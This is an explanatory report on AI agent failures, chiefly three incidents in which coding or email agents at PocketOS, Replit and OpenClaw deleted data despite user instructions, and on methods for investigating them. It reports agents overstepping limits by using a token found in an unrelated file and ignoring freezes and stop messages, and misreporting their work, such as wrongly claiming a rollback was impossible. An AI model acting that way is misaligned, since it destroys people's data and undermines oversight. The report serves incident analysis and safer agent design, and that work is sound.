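Kröger and Barkett tested a way to detect such changes from a model's answers alone. They asked the model the same five questions many times on two occasions, converted the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measured how similar the two batches were on average. They then shuffled answers between the batches to see how often chance produced a difference as large. With Grok 4, the test detected a changed prompt in all 37 comparisons where the prompt had changed and raised no false alarms in the other 13.

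However, all 37 used the same altered prompt, which Kröger and Barkett had rewritten in several places to favour a conservative Christian worldview. A subtle edit would be harder to detect. The method can also react to even a typing error in the prompt, and it can't distinguish a new prompt from a retrained model. It would be most useful alongside a published history, because outsiders would know the history was incomplete if the answers changed without a matching edit.

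### The published prompts in 2026

The public record of changes to Grok's prompts has since stopped. In September 2026 the company, now called SpaceXAI, listed the last update as 18 November 2025, which was probably the edit The Verge had described. It has released new models since then, including Grok 4.6 (SiliconANGLE, *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities*, 2026). The prompt for an earlier 2026 version, *Grok 4.3 Beta System Prompt* (2026), is available only through a collection of leaks. By April 2026, Willison described Anthropic as the only major AI lab that publishes the prompts of its chat products. SpaceXAI did publish the code and prompts of Grok Build, its coding agent, but in a single commit, so Willison could read the instructions but not how they had changed over time.

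The old repository still provided some evidence in January 2026, when people were using Grok to make sexualised images of others without their consent. Requests for suggestive or nudifying images averaged nearly 6,700 an hour early that month, according to Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X*. The published safety rules prohibited sexual material involving children, but they also included an instruction to "assume good intent", according to Ars Technica's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have "good intent"*. Tech Policy Press singled out another line, that the words "teenage" and "girl" don't necessarily mean somebody is under age.

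Those lines may have contributed, but testing that would require ablations on the full system, which outsiders don't have. Riana Pfefferkorn, an expert, told PBS that she couldn't see Grok's internal safety systems, but that xAI seemed to be adding safeguards gradually under public and regulatory pressure. Experts had been telling The Verge since the previous September that the company's approach was whack-a-mole.

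Ars Technica also found that the published rules had gone two months without an update. This suggests neglect, though the rules in use may have changed without being published, since xAI was still copying its prompts to the repository by hand in July 2025. Willison had urged xAI to automate the process so that every new prompt would appear there.

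## Three deletions that written instructions did not prevent

When Grok posted extremist material, xAI could switch it off and delete the posts. Lost data is harder to recover, and an agent connected to a database or a mailbox can destroy a lot of it before anybody notices. In three widely reported cases from 2025 and 2026, agents deleted data despite written instructions from their users meant to prevent it. All three agents then admitted to breaking those instructions. These admissions are poor evidence of what went wrong, even though they read like explanations.

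### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and tracking vehicles. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database, the one its customers were using. The company's founder, Jer Crane, gives the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing routine work in staging, a separate environment for testing changes, when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the unit of disk storage that holds a database at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company.

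To delete a volume, a program has to send Railway a token, which works like a password. The agent found one in a file that had nothing to do with its task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains, but it also worked for other operations, including deleting volumes. One request deleted the production volume and the backups attached to it, which took nine seconds by Crane's account.

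The latest backup Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people turned up to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings, and he spent the day rebuilding reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. Railway had recovered the data by 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

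Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had described both parts of this mistake a month earlier. In one example from an internal log of agents' misbehaviour, an agent hit a login error and began searching through files for other tokens instead of asking. The post also warns that an agent may assume a resource is only for testing when other people depend on it.

Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, saw the same use of found credentials in an experiment with small open models. They planted an administrator's credential in a table and gave the agents an account with fewer rights. Agents used the credential in only 24 of 4,032 trials, but most never came across it. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, saw it in 70 trials and used it in 20 of them, mostly to make a change that its own account didn't allow.

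### The rules in force and the barriers that were missing

Crane stresses that he was running a flagship model with explicit safety rules in the project's configuration. He hasn't published those rules in full, but the agent quoted two rules afterwards. One, written in capitals with an obscenity, was never to guess. The other began "NEVER run destructive/irreversible git commands" and made an exception for explicit requests. Crane says the agent's references fit Cursor's documented system prompt and his own project rules. But *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that the public account doesn't establish exactly what instructions reached the agent.

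The wording of the git rule did not cover deleting a Railway volume, though most people would see that its purpose did. The agent wrote as much when Crane questioned it, calling the deletion "far worse than a force push" (a git command that overwrites shared history). The rule against guessing did cover the deletion, but it could only help if the model first recognised that it was guessing.

A rule that names the limits of a task may work much better. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) gave agents harmless tasks and counted actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, such as deleting unrelated files. Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt spelled out what was allowed, but it overstepped in 17.1% of tasks without that statement (their statistics fit 13 tasks out of 76). This is good evidence for stating the scope, but no oversteps in 76 tasks is still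 compatible with a true rate of about 4%, or two oversteps a day for a team that gives an agent 50 tasks a day. Crane also had little reason to write a rule about this token, because he didn't know that it could delete anything.

Several barriers that don't depend on the model's compliance were missing or too weak.

| Barrier | On 24 April 2026 | What changed afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A token that fits the job | The token gave access to the whole account | Railway promised to make the choice of scope clearer |
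| Keeping tokens away from the agent | The token was in a file the agent could read | Railway encourages tools that keep no token on disk |
| Confirmation before deletion | None for a request sent by a program | None announced for such requests |
| A delay before deletion | 48 hours on Railway's website, none for programs | 48 hours for both |
| Backups that survive the deletion | The customer's backups went with the volume; Railway held others off site | Railway delays the deletion of backups too |
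| A check on the agent's commands | Nothing in Cursor stopped the request | No statement from Cursor in the days that followed |

Cursor advertises guardrails that can stop destructive commands, but Crane doesn't say whether his copy was set to ask before running one. He also cites a December 2025 incident in which an agent acknowledged the instruction "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team attributed this to a bug in the code meant to enforce the restriction, so structural controls can fail too.

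### Where Crane and Railway disagree

Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's version in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He and Crane agree on what the agent did but disagree on what Railway had offered its customers.

Crane says that Railway's tokens can't be limited at all, so every one is "effectively root" (able to do anything). Abdelwahab answers that a token can cover an account, a workspace, a project or a single environment, and that PocketOS's token had the widest scope. He concedes that the process didn't make it obvious which to choose. A writer for The Daily WTF, a site about software blunders, tried creating a project token and found no option to narrow it. Crane is therefore wrong that no narrower token existed, but he has a point about limiting what a token can do, since Abdelwahab mentions no project token that can change domains but not delete volumes.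 A token limited to staging would probably have saved the production database, but one limited to the production environment would not have.

They also disagree about the backups. Crane says Railway stores them in the same volume as the data, and quotes its documentation: "wiping a volume deletes all backups". According to Abdelwahab, Railway also keeps disaster backups off site for every customer, and the deletion only made the backups "look unavailable" on the website. The recovery shows that copies existed, but Crane couldn't see them, and for more than a day Railway couldn't tell him whether they would help. He therefore had no backup he could use himself. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* still says nobody could recover the backups, which was how it looked on the first weekend.

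Railway's own people also gave different accounts of the failure. Jake Cooper, the chief executive, replied to Crane that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". Abdelwahab wrote that the API, through which programs send Railway commands, had checked the token and carried out the request, as it always had. Cooper may have been thinking of the website, where deletions already had a delay.

### A delay covers more than a permission does

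The 48-hour delay is the most useful of Railway's changes because it protects against deletions no matter who makes the call or why, whether an agent misread a rule or a tired engineer pasted the wrong volume number. But if an agent deletes something on a Friday evening and nobody notices until Monday, the 48 hours will have passed. The delay also doesn't stop an agent from logging in to the database and emptying the tables one by one.

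Some of Railway's other advice is weaker than its post suggests. Railway's Guardrails feature had two policies at the time, and neither would have blocked this deletion because both limit how customers expose their services to the public internet. Abdelwahab also says that an agent can't "go rogue" through Railway's official connector for AI tools, which offers a fixed set of operations. That only helps with agents that use the connector, and this one instead used a token it found on disk.

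Kaya and colleagues measured how much permissions and backups help when an agent's commands reach the database itself. They used a script, with no model involved, to run 22 typical mistakes on four common databases. Each vendor's minimum documented backup set-up undid every loss of protected records. Narrower permissions were less effective in trials with live agents. They stopped agents from dropping whole tables, but on four of the databases the loss of original records hardly changed, because the agents still had permission to delete rows one at a time. A permission, like a written rule, covers only what its author thought of, while a backup outside the agent's reach also covers unforeseen mistakes if somebody notices them in time.

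### Replit: a freeze that existed only as text

Replit's agent builds and hosts apps for people who may not be programmers. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was about a week into building an app when the agent deleted his live database. He had declared what Fortune (2025) calls a "code and action freeze", but the agent ran a command that pushes changes to the database, and the command wiped the data. Hackaday (2025) quotes two lines from replit.md, the project's rule file, that the agent said it had violated: "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission" and "always show ALL proposed changes before implementing".

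Unlike the git rule at PocketOS, these lines plainly covered what happened. Lemkin also had evidence that they didn't work. Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database* reproduces the post in which he announced the deletion and complained that Replit had been "constantly ignoring code freezes". Nothing in the software seems to have enforced a freeze. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by promising a mode in which users could plan and chat without risking their code, according to flyingpenguin's *Failure to RTFM Leads to Viral Integrity Vibe Breach by Replit*.

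Replit's larger change was to give each app separate development and production databases. Previously, development and production had shared one database, as Thom explains in *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit*. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes the first version of the change, which appeared within days. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent's sessions connect to the development database, and for most apps the agent can view production data only through a read-only copy. If the agent ran the same command today, it would damage test data, regardless of the instructions in its rule file.

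Changes to the database's structure still have to move from development to production. Replit gave that job to a conventional program that works the same way each time. A badly designed change could still do harm in production, but only once the user publishes the app.

Lemkin recovered his data with Replit's rollback feature, which returns an app to an earlier state. Kaya and colleagues point out that the data survived in a similar way at PocketOS and at DataTalks.Club, where a coding agent deleted a database hosted by Amazon and its automated snapshots in February 2026. Amazon's support staff restored that database from an internal copy. In all three cases, the instructions didn't stop the agent, and the surviving copy was somewhere the agent couldn't reach.

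### OpenClaw: an instruction given in conversation

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and connect to their email and other accounts. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked it to suggest what to archive or delete in an inbox, and added "don't action until I tell you to". But it deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

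In posts that Willison reproduces, Yue says that the instruction disappeared. It had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that the harness had to summarise the history, a step called compaction, and "it lost my original instruction".

This explanation is probably right. VelvetShark, who writes as an OpenClaw maintainer, confirms in *OpenClaw Memory Masterclass* that instructions given only in chat may not survive compaction, while rule files do, because OpenClaw reloads them from disk. The difference between the test inbox and the real one also fits. But outsiders haven't been able to check, because, as CoClaw's *Summer Yue and the Inbox Deletion That Made Approval Feel Fragile* notes, no session log or review by OpenClaw's developers is public. Yue allowed that a leftover instruction to "be proactive" might also have played a part. She had deleted every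 one she could find in the agent's files, but said she might have missed one.

Compaction also can't explain the whole incident. The screenshots Willison describes show her writing "Do not do that" at 6:01 p.m., "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, while the agent kept issuing commands. Those messages were new, and VelvetShark says that compaction leaves the most recent part of a conversation intact. Perhaps the harness held them back until the agent had finished its current task. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that OpenClaw has a built-in stop command triggered by a plain "stop", which Yue's longer messages may not have matched. Whatever the reason, she needed a reliable way to stop the agent, in addition to having it remember her instruction.

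The agent told Yue that it had saved another hard rule to its memory, to "show the plan, get explicit approval, then execute", and that it wouldn't happen again. VelvetShark says the rule went into MEMORY.md, a file that OpenClaw loads in every session. This patch fits the suspected cause better than most instruction patches do, because a rule in that file would survive compaction.

Keeping the rule in MEMORY.md still leaves gaps, as VelvetShark's own guide shows. OpenClaw cuts the file off after 20,000 characters by default, so a rule can drop out of the prompt again if the file grows too long. The guide's advice to have the agent record every correction as a new rule makes the file longer, though the guide also says to keep it under 100 lines. Helper agents started by the main one don't load MEMORY.md, so a helper told to tidy the inbox would never receive the rule. The agent also kept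 its ability to delete mail. VelvetShark recommends permission gates and tool restrictions for real safety, and a mail connection that could only read and label messages would have made the missing instruction harmless.

### What an agent's confession is worth

Crane asked the PocketOS agent why it had deleted the volume, and calls its reply "the agent on the record, in writing". The agent wrote, "I violated every principle I was given". It said it had guessed instead of verifying, had acted without being asked, and had not understood what it was doing or read Railway's documentation.

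The agent's reply came from a model that received the conversation so far, probably including the rules, the commands, their results and Crane's question, and generated a likely continuation. After a disaster and several broken rules, a likely continuation is an apology that lists those rules. A confession carries weight in court because the person remembers something that others don't know, but a different model that had never touched the database could write nearly the same confession as the agent from the same text.

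Parts of the confession could easily be checked against a complete log, which would show whether the agent had opened Railway's documentation or looked up which environment the volume belonged to. But a log of commands can't show whether the agent guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, which is the claim that matters most. If it did, it misunderstood the facts and might have obeyed a rule about production data if it had known the deletion would affect production. Otherwise, the problem would need a different fix.

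Any reasoning the model wrote before the deletion would be better evidence, since nobody had yet asked it to explain its actions. Even that reasoning can be incomplete. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which models used hints that researchers had planted in the prompt, but mentioned them in only a minority of their written reasoning.

How a model is asked about a decision also affects its explanation. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026), researchers asked three older models to explain an automated system's decisions in 20 cases where the decision was demonstrably wrong. Two of the models justified it in 16 cases and the third in 19, using correct figures throughout. The researchers attributed this to the framing of the request, which invited a coherent justification. Lemkin, by contrast, pressed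 Replit's agent hard and even asked for a grovelling letter of apology, as Goedecke notes in *Do not yell at the language model*. The agent made statements such as "I destroyed months of work in seconds", though Lemkin had started the project only about a week earlier. It also said that it had panicked, which may reflect how a person would explain such a mistake more than what happened inside the model.

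Replit's agent wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't roll back the deletion. The rollback worked, and The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already described the feature. Hackaday repeated the agent's claim as fact. Kaya and colleagues found similar problems when agents reported on damage they had just done. After at least a fifth of the harmful trials, the agent left no usable report, usually because it had used up its allowed steps. At least 4% of the reports that agents did write overlooked or denied the damage.

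Researchers disagree about how much models can know about their own workings. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) states that models have no access to the processes behind their answers. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) give the best reason to doubt this in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They asked 18 models to make yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain them. Other models then predicted each model's answer to a slightly different case, with and without the explanation. The explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the wrong predictions, so a predictor that was wrong 20 times in 100 without them would be wrong about 13 to 18 times with them. Explanations from other models, even stronger ones, helped less, so a model's own account seems to contain something that an outsider can't work out.

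This is evidence for giving explanations some weight, but it doesn't apply easily to Crane's case. The explanations were for small decisions, and nobody was angry. Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled every predictor into a wrong answer. Knowing one's usual criteria is also different from having a record of what caused one action. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models can report accurately, but not consistently, on an idea that researchers have planted in their internal activity. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found that four open models often reported such tampering when the researchers had changed only the prompt. The models may have noticed that something was odd without knowing what.

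An investigator can still use a confession as a list of possible causes to test. For example, to test "I guessed that the volume was staging only", the investigator can replay the task with the volume clearly labelled as production and see whether the agent still deletes it. The result is evidence whether or not the confession was sincere.

### Four ways an instruction can fail

"The agent ignored its instructions" covers several different failures, and a new sentence helps with only some of them.

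| How the instruction fails | What an investigator would find | Closest case | Would another sentence help? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No longer in context | The text sent to the model before the action doesn't contain it | OpenClaw, probably | Yes, if the harness reloads it every time |
| Misapplied | It is there, but the agent doesn't connect it with the case or has the facts wrong | PocketOS, probably | Only in cases that the new wording names |
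| Outweighed | The agent breaks it when another goal conflicts with it and follows it otherwise | Replit or PocketOS, possibly | Perhaps, if it makes clear which goal comes first |
| Ignored | It is there and clearly applies, nothing conflicts with it, and the agent still breaks it in some runs | Replit, possibly | Not much, since the first one was already clear |

The first failure is the easiest to confirm, because a team only has to read what the model received. The other three look identical in a log, so to tell them apart the team would have to replay the task many times while changing the wording, the facts available to the agent or the competing goal.

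The Replit case shows how hard this is to do from outside. Lemkin and the agent had rewritten the app's main pages on the day of the deletion. If the freeze was already in force, the agent had a standing ban on changes and a user who kept asking for them, so it may have given the ban less weight. That explanation doesn't apply if he declared the freeze only after the rewrite, and his published posts don't establish which came first. At PocketOS, the agent may similarly have put fixing the credential mismatch ahead of the rule against guessing, even if the rule about git was just too narrow.

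Replit didn't need to know which of these four things had happened before it separated the databases, and the separation would work whichever it was. This is a practical reason to make structural fixes when the cause is uncertain.

### Asking a person first

Crane's first demand is that destructive operations require a confirmation an agent can't complete by itself. Yue wanted much the same for her inbox. Many coding agents already ask before they run a command, but people stop reading the questions. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approve 93% of its permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

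A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because a perfectly attentive user would approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless. So Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who did coding work without knowing what the study was measuring. Once in each session, Anthropic replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is good evidence of fatigue.

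Anthropic's auto mode, in which a second model checks commands automatically, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it missed. Using both would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, and let 110 dangerous commands through.

The testers had less to lose than Crane did, because they were working in an environment set up for the study, not on their own company's data. Anthropic was also making the case for its own product. The check did worse in the company's earlier test on real incidents, where it missed 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had overstepped. In March Anthropic wrote that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems, and in August it still recommended that people review changes to production. The experiment suggests that people rarely review carefully when they get dozens of prompts.

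People also switch the prompts off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers on one team who had disabled approvals because the interruptions slowed them down. Their machines held credentials that could reach production databases, and two of their agents deleted tables in production. Both tables were temporary and the developers meant to rebuild them, so the deletions did no harm and the organisation didn't treat them as security incidents. This is an anecdote, but it shows how a team can have the same exposure as PocketOS without an accident.

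Confirmation prompts could work better if they were rare and showed what could be lost. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes before starting work, compared with 3% of individual commands. That gap must be partly because a plan gives people more to disagree with, but it also shows that they read some of what they are asked to approve. The command that deleted PocketOS's database identified the volume only by a code beginning "3d2c42fb" and didn't mention production, so even an attentive person could have approved it. Crane suggests making users type the volume's name, which would at least show them the word "production" if the name contained it.

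## Five investigation methods applied to the PocketOS deletion

Crane blamed Cursor, Railway and the way Railway stores backups, and his proposals follow from that. An investigator using another method on the same facts might have recommended a new line in the rule file or a review of who now uses Railway's API. The five analyses below are illustrations, not findings, and rely on the public accounts by Crane and Railway's Abdelwahab, neither of which includes the log of the agent's session.

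All five methods lack an account of where the agent found the volume's identifier, which it needed along with a token to delete the volume. Crane explains where it found the token, but neither he nor Abdelwahab accounts for the identifier. If a staging configuration file pointed to the production volume by mistake, PocketOS had a fault that nobody has mentioned and that could also have misled a careful engineer. If the agent asked Railway for a list of volumes and picked the wrong one, the repair would be different. The agent later wrote that it hadn't checked whether the identifier was "shared across environments", which suggests the volume was shared but doesn't establish it. With a complete log, an investigator could probably answer the question in minutes.

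### The five whys

Two people could ask the five whys about PocketOS honestly and finish in different places.

| Question | Answers about the agent | Answers about the token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Why did the rental firms lose their bookings? | The agent deleted the production volume | A single request deleted the production volume |
| Why? | It was trying to clear a credential mismatch and didn't check what the volume held | Railway's API accepted the agent's token |
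| Why? | The rule against guessing didn't make it check | The token had access to the whole account |
| Why? | The more specific rule named only git commands | Railway's process didn't make the choice of access obvious |
| Why? | Nobody had foreseen an agent deleting a volume | Railway had designed the process for engineers |
| "Root cause" | A gap in the rules | Tokens that allow too much by default |
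| Repair | Add "never delete a volume" | Make narrow tokens the default |

The last answer in each column is partly a guess, although Abdelwahab writes that Railway spent its first five years building for engineers. The first repair is an instruction patch that PocketOS could make in a minute, and the second is a structural fix that only Railway could make.

The MIT OpenCourseWare course notes *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* call the belief in a single cause "root cause seduction" and warn that it leads to a game of whack-a-mole. For example, an agent that obeyed the rule about volumes could still delete a domain, or empty the database without deleting the volume.

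Neither column reaches the backups, because the first answer in each was about the deletion. If the investigator had first asked "why were the bookings still missing a day later?", the answers would have been about copies of the data. The opening question can therefore matter as much as the five answers.

### A postmortem with several contributing factors

A postmortem of the deletion might list the factors below. The table also shows how well the public accounts support each one.

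| Factor | Support | Who could act | Possible action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credential mismatch in staging (the trigger) | Crane's account, with no explanation of the mismatch | PocketOS | Find out why the credentials didn't match |
| The agent deleted a volume without asking | The request is public, but the reason comes only from the agent's confession | Cursor, Anthropic | Hold deletion requests for approval; train the model to ask |
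| The agent could read the token | Both accounts agree | PocketOS | Keep tokens where the agent can't read them |
| The token covered the whole account | Both agree, but they dispute what else was on offer | PocketOS, Railway | Replace it with the narrowest token that works |
| The API deleted immediately | Both agree | Railway | Add a delay (done) |
| The newest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old | Crane's account; Railway held other copies | PocketOS | Copy the data daily to another provider and practise restoring it |
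| Nobody could say for over 30 hours whether recovery was possible | Crane's account | Railway | Publish a recovery procedure with a time limit |

This gives PocketOS several things it can do on its own. Crane's post reads somewhat like a postmortem, but all five changes he demands are for vendors to make. That is understandable in a public complaint written a day after the deletion, and he may have changed PocketOS's own practices privately. He does advise other Railway customers to audit their tokens and keep a second copy of their data.

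A postmortem also covers the recovery. After Crane restored the old backup, PocketOS's newest customers no longer had accounts, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them. He expected the clean-up to take weeks. A practice restore might have exposed this mismatch beforehand.

A weakness of this method is that some of the fixes belong to another company. PocketOS can write "add a delay to the API" in its plan, but it can't assign the work to a Railway engineer. The list also doesn't rank its factors. A token limited to staging, a delay or a recent copy of the data stored elsewhere would each probably have saved the bookings, so the team would still have to choose by cost and by how many other accidents each would prevent.

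### CAST: who was supposed to control what

CAST, short for Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory, is Leveson's procedure for investigating accidents as failures of control. Its basic unit is the control loop. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) describes this loop as a controller that acts on a process and receives feedback from it. The controller, which can be a person or a program, relies on a process model, its picture of the process's state. Accidents can happen when that picture is wrong.

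Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* sets out the procedure. After listing the events, investigators define the hazard and the safety constraints (the limits the system must stay within). They draw the control structure that should enforce those limits and examine its lowest level, the physical equipment. Then they work upwards, asking at each level why the level above allowed the weakness. Finally, they make recommendations for every level and make someone responsible for checking that the recommendations worked.

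For PocketOS, the hazard is the loss of live customer data with no copy that anyone can restore in time. A constraint for Railway might be that no single request can destroy data irreversibly. The book requires that whoever has to enforce a constraint be able to do so. PocketOS can't control Railway's API, so its own constraint would be to keep a usable copy somewhere else.

| Controller | What it controls | Assumption behind its actions | Feedback it may have lacked |
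| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PocketOS, the user | The agent's task, files and tokens | The token was only for managing domains | A plain list of what the token allowed |
| Cursor | Which of the model's commands run | Not public | A way to recognise a deletion inside a web request |
| Anthropic | The model's tendencies, through training | Not public | Reports of near misses from operators |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The commands it requests | The deletion would affect only staging, by its own later account | The volume's name and environment, shown before the deletion |
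| Railway | What a request can do to a volume | Whoever sends a request knows what it will do | Whether a person, a script or an agent was calling |

Anthropic trains the model, Cursor puts it in a harness, PocketOS gives that harness a task and some files, and Railway carries out the resulting requests. Feedback has to pass back through the same chain, and little of it did. Railway's API returned no warning that the agent could have used, and the process for creating tokens had not warned Crane either.

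CAST differs most from a postmortem at the upper levels. In Leveson's example, a reactor at Shell's chemical plant in the Dutch town of Moerdijk exploded in 2014 although the protective devices worked as designed. Operators and designers all believed that the chemical used to warm the reactor couldn't react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition later changed and nobody repeated the tests.

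Railway's API had a similar history. Running any authenticated request immediately was reasonable when most requests came from scripts that engineers had written. Abdelwahab acknowledges that agents are stretching the assumptions behind the API. According to Crane, Railway was promoting a connector for AI tools the day before the deletion, so it knew its users were changing. Leveson recommends writing down such assumptions and watching for signs that they no longer hold. Railway could, for example, track how many deletion requests come from agents and review its safeguards when the number rises.

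A CAST investigator would also ask who decided to put a 48-hour delay on deletions made through the website but not on those made through the API. Somebody at Railway had evidently seen the danger of hasty deletions, but neither public account explains why the delay didn't cover the API.

CAST works less well for the model. Its investigators assume that people had good reasons for what they did, and ask them for those reasons. An agent's explanations after the fact are poor evidence, so investigators have to rely on logs for this part.

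Breadth also has drawbacks. The book's worked example, an accident at a chemical company called Citichem, ends with 33 recommendations for managers, government and the community, in addition to those for the equipment. By the book's own account, many of them are standard safety management. The evidence on PocketOS is also uneven. Railway explained its design in public, while Cursor and Anthropic have said so little that two rows of the table are nearly empty. Railway may look worse than the others partly because it published more.

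### A framework made for agents

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods from aviation and other fields that study human error, and sorts possible causes into three groups.

System factors stay the same from one use to the next. They include training data, training methods, the system prompt and scaffolding, which is what Ezell and colleagues call the harness code around the model. Contextual factors are specific to one occasion, such as the task, the tools and the information available. Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted. Ezell and colleagues use these labels to describe behaviour, without claiming that an agent has a humanlike mind.

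The investigator lists hypotheses in each group, then looks for the evidence that would decide between them.

| Group | Hypothesis about PocketOS | Evidence needed | What is public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System: prompt | The rule on destructive commands was too narrow | The full text sent to the model | Two rules, as the agent quoted them |
| System: scaffolding | Cursor's guardrails were off or didn't cover web requests | Cursor's settings and component logs | Nothing |
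| System: training | The model tends to work around errors instead of asking | Training records, and tests on other tasks | Nothing specific to this incident |
| Context: task | The request left unclear what the agent could change | The user's messages | Crane's description of the task as routine |
| Context: tools | The token allowed more than the task needed | The token's permissions | Confirmed by Railway |
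| Context: information | Nothing identified the volume as production | Every tool output before the deletion | Only the final command |
| Cognitive: understanding | The agent treated the volume as a staging volume | Reasoning written before the deletion | The later confession |
| Cognitive: decision | The agent recognised the risk and went ahead | The same reasoning | The later confession |

The last two rows call for different repairs. If the agent misunderstood which volume it was deleting, clearer labels might help. If it mentioned the risk in its reasoning and continued anyway, clearer labels would help little. The developer would have to change the model, or someone else would have to block the command.

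Ezell and colleagues had the same problem with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a malicious email extract private data. The public information didn't show whether Copilot had failed to recognise the hidden commands as malicious or had recognised them and complied anyway.

The most practical part of the framework is therefore its list of things to save. Ezell and colleagues want incident reports to give the exact model and system version, settings such as temperature (how random the word choice is), and a description of each tool and its capabilities. They also want developers and operators to keep the complete inputs and outputs of every component, along with a history of changes, and to show them to investigators on request. For tools, these records include how the agent got access and the tool's state before and after use.

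These records can disappear quickly. Anthropic's 2025 policy, as cited by Ezell and colleagues, was to keep inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and longer for violations of its usage policies or where the law required it. If the same default applied to this session, Anthropic would have deleted its copy by late May 2026 unless somebody asked to preserve it. Some customers have agreements under which the developer stores nothing. Cursor or PocketOS may also have kept a copy.

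The framework explains the agent's request better than the resulting damage. The category "excessive tool access" covers the token, but no category clearly covers backups that are deleted along with the original, or a hosting company that can't say whether it can recover the data. An investigator who used only this framework might explain the agent's behavior well but still leave PocketOS without a separate backup of its bookings.

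### Counterfactual replay and ablation

To replay the deletion, PocketOS's engineers would build a fake version of Railway's API with a staging volume and a production volume, and put a token in an unrelated file. They would load the same model, prompts and rules, cause the credential mismatch, and run the task many times to see how often the agent deletes the production volume. Then they would change one thing at a time.

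| Change | Claim it tests |
| --- | --- |
| Limit the token to staging | The deletion needed account-wide access |
| Show "production" beside the volume's identifier | The agent didn't know which volume it was deleting |
| Add "never delete a volume" | A missing rule made the difference |
| Remove "never guess" (an ablation) | The existing rule was having some effect |

Testing the first change partly means testing ordinary software. Railway's server should refuse every request that uses a staging token to delete a production volume, so a few attempts are enough to check that. The agent may then stop or look for another token. That depends on the model, so testing it takes many runs.

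Chance matters because a model can behave differently each time it receives the same text. Suppose the agent deletes the production volume in 5% of replays. The probability that three runs in a row are clean, with no fix at all, is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.857

or about 86%. Somebody who adds a rule, sees three clean runs and declares success would be right to expect the same result from a rule about the weather. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's replays used only three runs per version.

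Rejecting a 5% failure rate at 95% confidence takes at least 59 runs, all of them clean. If the failure rate were 5%, the chance of seeing only clean runs would be 0.95^58 ≈ 0.051 after 58 runs and 0.95^59 ≈ 0.048 after 59, and it has to be below 0.05.

Even 59 clean runs don't show that the fix was responsible, unless the team already knows that the rate without it is 5%. If the team has to measure that rate too, 59 runs without the fix would produce about three deletions on average. Even if the fix did nothing, all three would land in the unfixed group by luck about one time in eight. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% threshold, the team needs about 160 runs with the fix and 160 without, assuming the fix works perfectly. Detecting a fix that only halves the rate would take about 900 runs of each.

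If the team still has the logs, it can test a fix with fewer runs by restarting the agent from the exact text the model received just before it began looking for a token. The deletion is probably much more common from that point than from the start of the task. If half of the restarted runs end in a deletion, an ineffective fix would have only a 3% chance of producing five runs in a row without a deletion. But a late restart isn't a fair test of a fix that would have taken effect earlier, such as a clearer task description, which might have kept the agent from ever reaching that point.

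PocketOS could attempt a rough replay today, but outsiders can't reproduce the incident because they don't have the full prompt, the tool outputs, Cursor's settings or the layout of the staging environment. The agent might also behave more carefully if the replay's fake API looked like a test. Once Anthropic withdraws Opus 4.6, a replay would have to use a different model, so it would no longer test how Opus 4.6 behaves.

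### What each method costs, and how to check its answer

The costs below are rough estimates for an incident of this size.

| Method | Cost | Needed from other companies | How to check the causal claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
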